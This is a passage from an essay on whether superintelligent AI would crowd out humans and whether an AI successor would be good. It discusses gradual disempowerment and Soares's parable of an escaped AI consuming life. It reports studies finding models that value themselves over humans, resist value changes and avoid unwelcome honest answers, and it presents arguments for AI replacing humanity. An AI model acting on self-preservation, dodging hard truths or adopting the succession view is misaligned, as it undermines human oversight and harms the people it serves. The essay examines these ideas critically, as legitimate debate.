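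An AI that kept humans for their conversation or their discoveries would face similar choices. Humans might fare better than hens, because people who are miserable or afraid often do poor creative work. But the AI would look for the conditions that needed the fewest resources while people still did good work, and many people with wretched lives have written good novels. It would also have reason to decide who had children with whom. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even farmers who know their cattle individually don't let them mate as they choose, because the farm's future profits depend on breeding.

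Even these animals may not be safe as a species. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, far fewer cows will exist. Some farms have improved, partly because some people care about the animals themselves and have enough power to pressure farmers. If AIs held all the power, at least one of them would have to care about humans in that way.

### Whether people need to be in charge

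Musk told Patel that it would be foolish to assume humans could keep control of a vastly more intelligent AI. Patel also doubted that humans could keep 99% of the control, and said that anyone who tried would be "asking for a coup". Patel had asked earlier whether humans and AIs might trade without either controlling the other.

Most people alive today have very little control over the world, and many of them live well. A shopkeeper in Luxembourg can't decide what the United States or China will do, but she has a say in how her town is run and can expect to keep her shop. A say in local decisions and some security may therefore be enough for a good life.

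How much it matters for people to have a say in decisions depends on the account of well-being. To a hedonist, it matters only if it leads to more pleasure. A desire theorist can value it because people usually know what they want better than their rulers do, although a superintelligence might know better still. On an objective-list theory that counts freedom as a good, people lose something when a guardian makes all their decisions, even if it always decides correctly.

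Security is harder to guarantee. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind and the slave has to stay in his favour. Humans in the Culture depend on its AIs in a similar way. Luxembourg is secure partly because its neighbours have made treaties and would resist an invader. A single AI that had taken over the world would have no neighbours, so a human vote would count only as long as the AI chose to respect it. Several AIs of similar strength might restrain each other, but humans would be secure only if those AIs also wanted to protect them.

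### Losing ground without violence

People could also lose their say without anyone taking it by force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they couldn't work without people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Firms therefore have to pay people and make what they want to buy. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had reason to educate their citizens and extend their rights. Cultures that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out.

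If machines did the work, all of these incentives would weaken. A firm that kept humans in charge of its decisions might lose business to faster rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. An ideology that harmed humans could keep spreading among AIs after its human followers were gone. The changes could reinforce each other, because companies that grew rich by replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

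Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but little influence over the states they live in. Under absolute disempowerment, people might become like cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them.

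Even if no AI wishes them harm, people can grow richer and still be able to afford less land. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income today, and over the next ten years the economy doubles every year while their total income doubles only once. The economy will be 1,024 times as large, and people will have twice their old income but only about 0.2% of the total. Food and gadgets might be cheap, but if rents rise as fast as the economy, a tenant's doubled income will pay for only 1/512 as much land as before.

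The AI researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. Humans own the capital now, he says, so when human wages disappear, the income will go to the humans who own the machines. If AIs did earn wages, competition among them might keep those wages low, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. He expects power to become concentrated in a few people, but doesn't see why they would lose it if their AIs were well aligned. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and a group that small could reach an agreement. He thinks a few people seizing extreme power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to aligned AIs.

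One weakness in his argument is that legal ownership doesn't always bring control. The British government collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it spends them. Kings fought to keep this power, however, and Charles I was executed in the process, so the example fits a violent takeover at least as well as a slow decline.

Good advisers might not be enough to stop people competing. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with its own superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or race to make threats they couldn't take back. The co-author wasn't sure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent.

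Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would organise against AI as they came to fear it, and that the conflict could change the course of events before the most advanced systems arrived. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but strikes work only while employers need workers, so opposition would have to come early.

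Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies selling assistants that flatter their users and play down the long-term danger. People who use these assistants get ahead of their neighbours, then adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the belief that an AI's goal of making paperclips is as good as any other. People who see the problem can keep their share only by using the same assistants, and humanity's total share keeps shrinking.

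For most people, it may not matter much which of them is right. If Davidson is right, a few humans keep control, but everyone else still loses their wages and much of their political influence. Whether they flourish then depends on how generous those few are. The few would at least be human, and with their AIs' help they could be generous while giving up very little.

### Four ways to protect a good life

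Human oversight would let people correct an AI that had the wrong idea of a good life. They could complain and change its instructions without first settling the argument between hedonists and their critics. But this works only while the overseers can understand what the AI is doing and make it obey. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to supervise closely. Overseers might also use their position to serve their own interests.

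Property and legal rights would protect people from an AI that obeyed the law but didn't care about them. They would also let people disagree about how to live, since one owner could build a monastery and another a racetrack. But they would do little for people who owned nothing, and they would fail if the AI became stronger than the courts. Even a law-abiding superintelligence might persuade people to sell their land one contract at a time, so a right to a home might be secure only if nobody could sell it.

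A rule against harming people would give them a stronger guarantee than an AI's slight care for them, because it would limit how the AI could pursue its other goals. The AI could spread intelligence anywhere as long as it hurt nobody, and it could not kill someone to gain extra galaxies, however many there were.

Such a rule is hard to write. If a new factory raised everyone's risk of death by one in a billion, it would be expected to kill eight of the eight billion people alive. A strict rule would forbid the factory and nearly everything else, so the designers would have to allow some risk. An AI could also follow two reasonable orders in a way that nobody wanted. As Musk told Patel the story of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith without letting them know about it, and concluded that it should deliver them dead. Musk's own lesson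 from the story was that nobody should make an AI lie. Even a perfect rule against harm wouldn't require the AI to give anyone a good life, because it could obey by keeping everyone safe in a dull reserve.

Direct care for people would give an AI a reason to make their lives better even when nobody could force it to. That care would go wrong if the AI cared about the wrong thing. An AI that cared only about pleasure might drug everyone. One that cared about satisfied desires might give people desires that were easier to satisfy, and one with a list of what makes a life good might force people to make friends and study music. Musk's instruction to "expand human consciousness" could mean more people, longer lives or altered brains. An AI would be safer if it cared about the people who already exist and about what they would choose if they understood their options.

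If humans can't control a superintelligence, as Musk expects, they can't supervise it or enforce their rights against it. They would depend on the rules and the care for humans that its developers had already given it.

### What current models seem to care about

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what 23 language models valued. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first. They then estimated a utility for each event from the answers.

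To compare lives, they varied the number at stake and fitted a curve to the results:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, or of years of healthy life, and *a* and *b* are constants for each group. If *a* is 1 for two groups and *b* is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first group is worth as much to the model as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. It valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AIs above that of certain humans. Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options sampled. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which is bad for human oversight. More reassuringly, they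 tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

The figures for lives depend heavily on how the question is asked. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that it values two lives equally. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini chose saving lives over receiving $30 in more than 99.9% of cases. These retests concerned groups of humans, but GPT-4o's apparent preference for itself came from the same kind of forced choice, so it may depend just as heavily on how the question is asked.

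Others have continued to use the method. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium compared how models value lives by race and sex, and found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that valued them roughly equally. The Center for AI Safety has applied it to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to rank countries and companies.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticise such studies because the models only say what they prefer and never face the consequences. They had 20 models carry out the tasks that the models chose. In one experiment, the models chose among 200 questions to answer. 180 came from Quora, and the researchers wrote the other 20 to invite the kind of text that models produce when they can write whatever they like. Nearly all the models preferred these "leisure" questions.

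The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues put the effect at −310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one from the comparison group only about 14% of the time. This is a problem for Davidson's argument, because he relies on truthful AIs to tell people that they are losing power. Those people could still insist on an answer if they knew what to ask.

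*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models treat other AIs in seven working situations, such as managing another AI or sharing a queue for computers with one. In one situation, a user asked the model to design an experiment that might distress another AI. The user didn't ask for a way for that AI to leave the experiment, but when the experiment involved an impossible task, Claude Opus 4.8 included one in 29% of trials, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers saw no model secretly sabotage the work.

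This is some evidence that models will act for an AI's benefit while working for a human, though it doesn't show that they would put the AI first. Cassel and colleagues point out that people oversee AIs by watching them, modifying them and shutting them down, and that an AI that cared about other AIs might want to protect them from all three. However, the researchers can't tell whether the models care about other AIs or just avoid anything that resembles harm.

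Some of the details are relevant to humans. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Claude helped more when it had to give up less to do so, which fits Christiano's hope that an AI would spare humans if that took little sacrifice. But Claude also showed more regard for larger models than for smaller ones, and a human mind would be very small compared with a superintelligence.

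## Whether a future of intelligence without humans would be good

Most people who argue about whether a superintelligence would crowd humans out agree that it would be terrible if it did. A few, including some who have helped to build AI, hold the *succession view*, that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

### Who holds the succession view

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early account of a future of intelligence without humans in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. They would work for humans for a time and then leave to seek their own fortunes, "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He didn't think much would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about humans, and people who wanted to go with them could copy their minds into machines.

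Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in 2025 that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation can decide on behalf of all humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He encourages people to feel proud of this. He says people have children without understanding how a child's intelligence works, but they will understand the minds they design, and those minds will design others. He ranks this change with the appearance of stars, planets and life. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

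He has also asked an audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone, and then asked "is it so bad?", according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*. But he told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and killing everyone would impose it.

Google co-founder Larry Page is often named as another supporter, but his view is known mainly from second-hand accounts, which may not represent it fairly. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider story about Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, where Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life forms. In the New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win.

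The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. They wrote on a website that they had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", and Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Taken literally, these statements express indifference to humans rather than a wish to see them gone.

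Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about what should replace us. He wants people to build a *worthy successor*, an AI so capable and wise that they would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he interviewed Sutton for a podcast series on the idea. He also organised a symposium in New York in September 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be just a tool for humans. In his own speech, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity is carrying for now, and asked why humans shouldn't hand it over if AI could carry it further.

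Musk may be moving towards this view. In 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) took him to mean that AI would trample humanity on its way to the stars. IBTimes UK's interpretation was that he now saw his old warning as a possible success but was still concerned about safety. Either reading is possible, because Musk didn't mention what happens to humans afterwards. In December he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive, according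 to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

People can accept replacement, or a permanent loss of power, without welcoming it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expects that, if all goes well, a benevolent AI will rule humanity for ever. He told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. Sutton's four reasons, even if they are all correct, support only this kind of acceptance, because an outcome can be unavoidable without being good.

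What replaces us also matters. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want new AIs to take humanity's place from people who want humans to turn themselves into digital beings. Torres considers both a threat to the human species, and doubts that digital beings, even ones that had once been human, would keep ordinary humans around for long. Alexander doubts that many people would merge with AI by default. Surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, he says, but nobody wants them to, and rewiring a whole brain would be much harder.

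It is unclear how many people share the succession view. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres claims that almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose digital beings taking over, but cites no survey. Torres is probably right that supporters are a small minority. But the supporters could still be right, so their best argument deserves an answer.

### The case for giving AIs everything

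The best argument for replacement doesn't depend on its being inevitable:

1. What matters is the total amount of valuable experience or achievement, whoever has it.
2. AIs could have far more of it than humans could from the same resources.
3. Resources are limited, so whatever humans use is lost to AIs.
4. So the resources should go to AIs, even if that leaves no humans.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give the most detailed support for the claim about resources. They call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined such beings in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being. He called them *utility monsters* and pointed out that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone else to them.

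Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest is that they might need very little to live on. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life for every month of human life. People could also copy digital minds in moments, so their numbers could grow until the hardware ran out.

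Digital minds might enjoy life more, too. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but it can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Evolution may therefore have made pain more intense than pleasure. It also made pleasures fade with repetition. A designer could leave out both limits and build a mind whose pleasures were as strong as the worst human agony. A digital mind might also have deeper friendships and keep them for centuries, which would add to its well-being on an objective-list account.

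Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a strange coincidence if the human brain happened to be the best size for producing well-being. If larger minds got more well-being from each unit of resources, it would be best to have a few giant minds, and if smaller minds did, it would be best to have a vast number of tiny ones. Much of the human brain may also be unnecessary for well-being. For instance, a large part of it processes detailed images, but blind people are no less aware than anyone else.

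*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims: that a single digital mind could get more out of a resource than a human, and that digital minds could outweigh humans by being very numerous. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who simply adds up well-being, but many people would save one patient's life before curing any number of headaches. They could accept that one mind with an enormously valuable life has a strong claim, and still deny that a trillion mildly contented programs outweigh a human being.

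People who aren't utilitarians would face a similar difficulty, because widely accepted rules about equality could leave humans with very little. Suppose a government shares $10 trillion a year equally among eight billion people, giving each person $1,250. If a trillion digital minds are also entitled to equal shares, everyone gets just under $10 a year, which might support a digital mind but not a human. If the digital minds could also vote, humans would cast less than 1% of the votes on whether to change the system.

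Shulman and Bostrom think people would change the rules on reproduction and voting if humans could reproduce as fast as digital minds. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set money aside for each child. If people could make copies of themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote. So limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory if people would apply the same limits to humans in the same situation.

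*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, goes further and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. Shiller assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally important trait, including consciousness, and that leaving out human vices and ageing will be fairly easy. He then relies on the principle that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even if different people are born as a result.

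Shiller defends this by starting from the common belief that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate. Our choice about the climate changes which people are born, because it changes when people meet and have children. The people who live in the ruined climate would not have existed if we had chosen differently, so as long as their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. If the choice is still wrong, it must be because their lives are worse than the ones we could have had in their place. Shiller thinks the same reason should lead us to choose better lives when we can, and that a well-designed artificial life could be much better than a human one.

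He proposes that each generation be smaller than the one before, without force or suicide. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species" but does not call it an obligation.

Some people would rather improve humans than replace them. He replies that building good minds from scratch will probably be easier, and that human bodies will always need a lot of food and space. Others object that our struggles make our lives meaningful. He grants that this is partly true, but says designers could give AIs whatever struggles were good for them, and that it would be remarkable if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of misery.

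Shiller acknowledges that someone might take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt the assumption that artificial minds could be conscious and that we could know it.

### Clever minds and valuable lives

Alexander admits that talk of consciousness can sound mystical, but he thinks it would be a loss, maybe a total one, if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever. He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete humans would also be conscious. But perhaps only a few kinds of useful information processing produce consciousness, and an AI might do without them. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a superintelligence would have to be conscious in the way that matters. If only experience has value, a galaxy of unconscious machines would have none, however much mathematics they did.

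Someone could avoid this problem by valuing satisfied desires, which an AI might have without being conscious. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could build a mind whose only desire was for at least fourteen stars to exist. A trillion such minds would have everything they wanted, but it's hard to believe that the universe would be better if they replaced humanity. Shulman and Bostrom mention that on some accounts, only reasonable desires count, or only desires that a mind endorses or has feelings about. Minds that met these restrictions would have to be more like people, and might need more resources.

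AIs could also be conscious and unhappy. Experts surveyed in 2025 disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. Their reasons for pessimism included mistreatment and designers who gave no thought to welfare. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if companies replaced digital minds whenever something better came out, as they now do with software, vast numbers of these minds might live only briefly before being deleted. The argument for replacing humans with AIs works only if the AIs would actually have good lives, not merely be capable of them.

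Intelligence alone doesn't make a life good or give someone a claim on resources. A doctor with one dose of painkiller gives it to the patient in more pain, even if another patient is more intelligent. Sutton explains why the most intelligent minds might win power, and Page reportedly thought the best would win, but winning doesn't make the winner's life more valuable than the loser's. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, however, thinks that beings with greater mental capacities can have higher moral status, so their interests count for more. If he's right, a superintelligence could matter more than a human. But many people believe that humans already have full moral status, which no other being could exceed.

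Patel made a related objection when Sutton suggested that people might think of AIs as their offspring. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them just because they were family. He thought people should raise AIs as good parents raise children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values. Patel didn't think so, but he pointed out that parents still manage to teach their children well.

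### What we owe to people who already exist

Many philosophers think people who exist have claims that merely possible people don't. In Jan Narveson's words, "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On this view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm people now alive. Shulman and Bostrom object that, taken strictly, the view also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Most people would reject it for that reason. A milder version that gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else is easier to accept.

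Appealing to the special claims of existing people protects humans only until super-beneficiaries exist, because they would then be existing people with claims of their own. A simple utilitarian would then have to give them everything and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful. Anyone who relies on this defence therefore has a strong reason to be careful about which minds anyone creates.

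Rights give people more lasting protection. Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, with their own hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humans to fight back. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for wanting to stop English colonists from wiping them out. Alexander concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is more advanced, and that aliens who wanted to kill everyone wouldn't be as superior as they thought. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

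Shiller also rules out force, and he accepts that a right to reproductive freedom might let people have human children. Some people will want children however happy the machines are, so without force his plan would probably shrink humanity rather than end it. He also limits his principle to sacrifices that are small for us, and many people would consider the end of humanity a very large sacrifice even if they lived out their own lives in comfort.

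Artificial descendants might reduce that sacrifice. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is a reason to have artificial offspring as well as human ones, not instead of them.

### Loyalty to humanity

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could favour humanity without apologising. In his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006), he denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. In his view, humans care about human lives because they are human, and they need no further justification. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know us well and conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams thought we could reasonably ask any humans who wanted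 to help the aliens which side they were on.

Shulman and Bostrom cite Williams but are wary of this argument, because people have often excused oppression and cruelty to animals by saying that they may favour their own group. They ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal or greater needs would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They accept that some digital minds will differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat, and that it may be right to treat very different minds differently. But this wouldn't justify denying rights to an exact emulation of a human brain.

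They also consider whether people could favour members of their own community, as governments do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. This would be less like racism, but it wouldn't always favour humans. Someone who had worked with an AI assistant for twenty years might be much closer to it than to a stranger on another continent.

Loyalty to humans is a better reason for keeping a place for them than for giving them everything. Most people think a mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but very few think she may let the stranger's child starve so that her own can have a tenth toy. Someone who accepts that kind of loyalty can want humans to have enough to live well without demanding most of the universe for them.

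### Why an AI's future might be empty

Soares argued in 2023 that a person could reject all special loyalty to humans, welcome every strange new mind, and still have good reason to oppose handing the future to AI. He says he would be delighted by a future full of odd artificial minds having fun in ways he couldn't understand, but he doesn't expect a superintelligence that people build in a hurry to create such a future.

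He thinks people go wrong by assuming that any advanced mind would share their own broad sympathies. In one of his parables, humans travelling through space meet a horde of alien drones who want to kill them for their resources. When the humans learn that the drones' queen is conscious, they expect her to respect other conscious beings. The drones reply that this is just a human habit. The humans may wish the queen well, but that doesn't make her any kinder. Likewise, wanting strange minds to flourish is a human value, and an AI will share it only if something causes it to.

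In another of Soares's parables, an engineer isn't worried about AI because he expects it to have complicated goals. The AI escapes, burns humanity and the rest of life on Earth for fuel, and spreads from star to star, killing young alien civilisations on the way. It then fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human shapes perform dances that satisfy drives left over from its training. No two puppets make the same speech, so the result is very complicated, but nobody is watching and the AI isn't conscious either. Soares uses the parable to argue that a future can be full of intelligence and variety and still contain nothing of value.

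Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that the only options are human supremacy and human replacement. They want humanity to build superintelligence some day, once people understand it much better, and they would like a future with many kinds of mind. An AI that cared only about its own goals would probably prevent such a future by using up resources that other civilisations needed. They also object to killing everyone who stands in the way of a better world, which they compare to a supervillain's plan.

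How worried we should be depends on how likely a superintelligence is to have such goals. Someone who shares Heylighen's hope that AIs will absorb human values from human writing would think them less likely. But even an optimist can't infer that an AI's future would be good from its greater intelligence alone. Page and some e/acc supporters seem to make roughly this inference.

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two stories. In the first, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy while most humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. The robots remember humans fondly, have political squabbles, and make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand James Joyce. In the second, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, which he could call basically fine or a catastrophe depending on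 the details.

Besides consciousness, he would want the AIs to be separate individuals and to care about art, science and philosophy. Millions of copies of one chatbot working together might be more like a hive than a nation of individuals, although they look separate. Even the paperclip machine would study physics, because physics would help it make paperclips, but it would have no such reason to make music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

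Alexander doesn't think AIs he would happily hand the future to will appear by default. Making a successor we could be proud of would take the same kind of work as making an AI we could trust with humanity's fate. Faggella, who wants the successor to be worthy, therefore has nearly as much reason as people who hope to keep humanity alive to want careful work on AI values.

### All, nothing or a ten-thousandth

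If that work succeeds and digital minds turn out to be conscious, happy and kind, humans might still have to give up resources to them. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds. The scores below are out of 100. The 99.99 and the 90 follow their estimates, and the others are round numbers added to complete the comparison.

| Who gets the resources | Score if total well-being is what matters | Score for an ordinary human |
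|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | Less than 1 | 100 |
| Digital minds get everything | 100 | 0 |
| Digital minds get 99.99%, humans 0.01% | 99.99 | 90 or more |

The human score in the last row is high despite the small share because 0.01% is already so much that very few people could think of a use for twice as much. That share of the Sun's output alone is about 220,000 times the sunlight Earth receives. If the affectable universe contains 10²¹ stars, 0.01% of them is 10¹⁷, or 12.5 million stars for each person alive today.

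Someone who favours digital minds would therefore lose only a ten-thousandth of what they want by leaving humans a share. They might still prefer to keep that ten-thousandth, but they should also allow for the chance that they are wrong about ethics. Suppose Ben gives a probability *q* to the view that human lives are what matter, and otherwise believes in total well-being. By the scores in the table, he should prefer sharing to giving digital minds everything if

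99.99 × (1 − *q*) + 90*q* > 100 × (1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is more than about 1 in 9,000. The same kind of calculation shows that he should prefer sharing to giving humans everything unless *q* is more than about 90%. So people with very different moral views should all choose to share.

Not every utilitarian would accept this calculation, because the table gives each moral view the same 100 points. A strict utilitarian could object that 10¹⁷ stars could support far more happy minds than the number of humans who have ever lived, so the total-well-being column should have a much larger scale. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, but they acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would lead people to give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if those people thought this was probably a mistake.

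Even a strict utilitarian should also see a practical reason to share. People who expect to lose everything will fight, or refuse to build digital minds at all. Suppose a plan that leaves nothing for humans has a 90% chance of leading to a good digital future. If offering humans their 0.01% raised that chance only to 90.01%, the expected score would still rise, from 90 to about 90.001 (0.9001 × 99.99). An offer not to wipe out humanity would probably raise the chance of cooperation by much more than 0.01 percentage points.

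Shiller's reply about diversity leads to a similar conclusion. He says people could keep "a token number of human beings around in small communities" if the species has some value of its own. He is thinking of Earth's resources, and AIs can't use land that is growing food for humans. Once AIs have reached other stars, a token share of the resources would support more humans than have ever lived, so his main reason for wanting fewer humans would almost disappear.

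The timing of the division matters a lot, however. A 0.01% share of Earth's land would be about 15,000 square kilometres, or less than two square metres per person. A fair agreement would therefore have to guarantee people enough to live on from the start, and set their share as a percentage only later, when there was much more to divide.

Digital minds would also have to keep the agreement after they became far more numerous and capable than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and who design their successors to want the same. They compare humans in such a world to groups that people protect even though supporting them takes a lot of resources, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

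Some people would object to designing minds to consent to an arrangement that benefits their makers. Parents who altered their children's genes to make them obedient would be doing something similar. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Programmers have to give an AI some preferences, so they can't leave the matter to nature as parents can. A child with engineered loyalties might also feel torn between them and her other desires, whereas designers might be able to build an AI that respected humans without inner conflict. If humans asked for only a ten-thousandth of the resources, the AI would be free to use almost everything for its own purposes.
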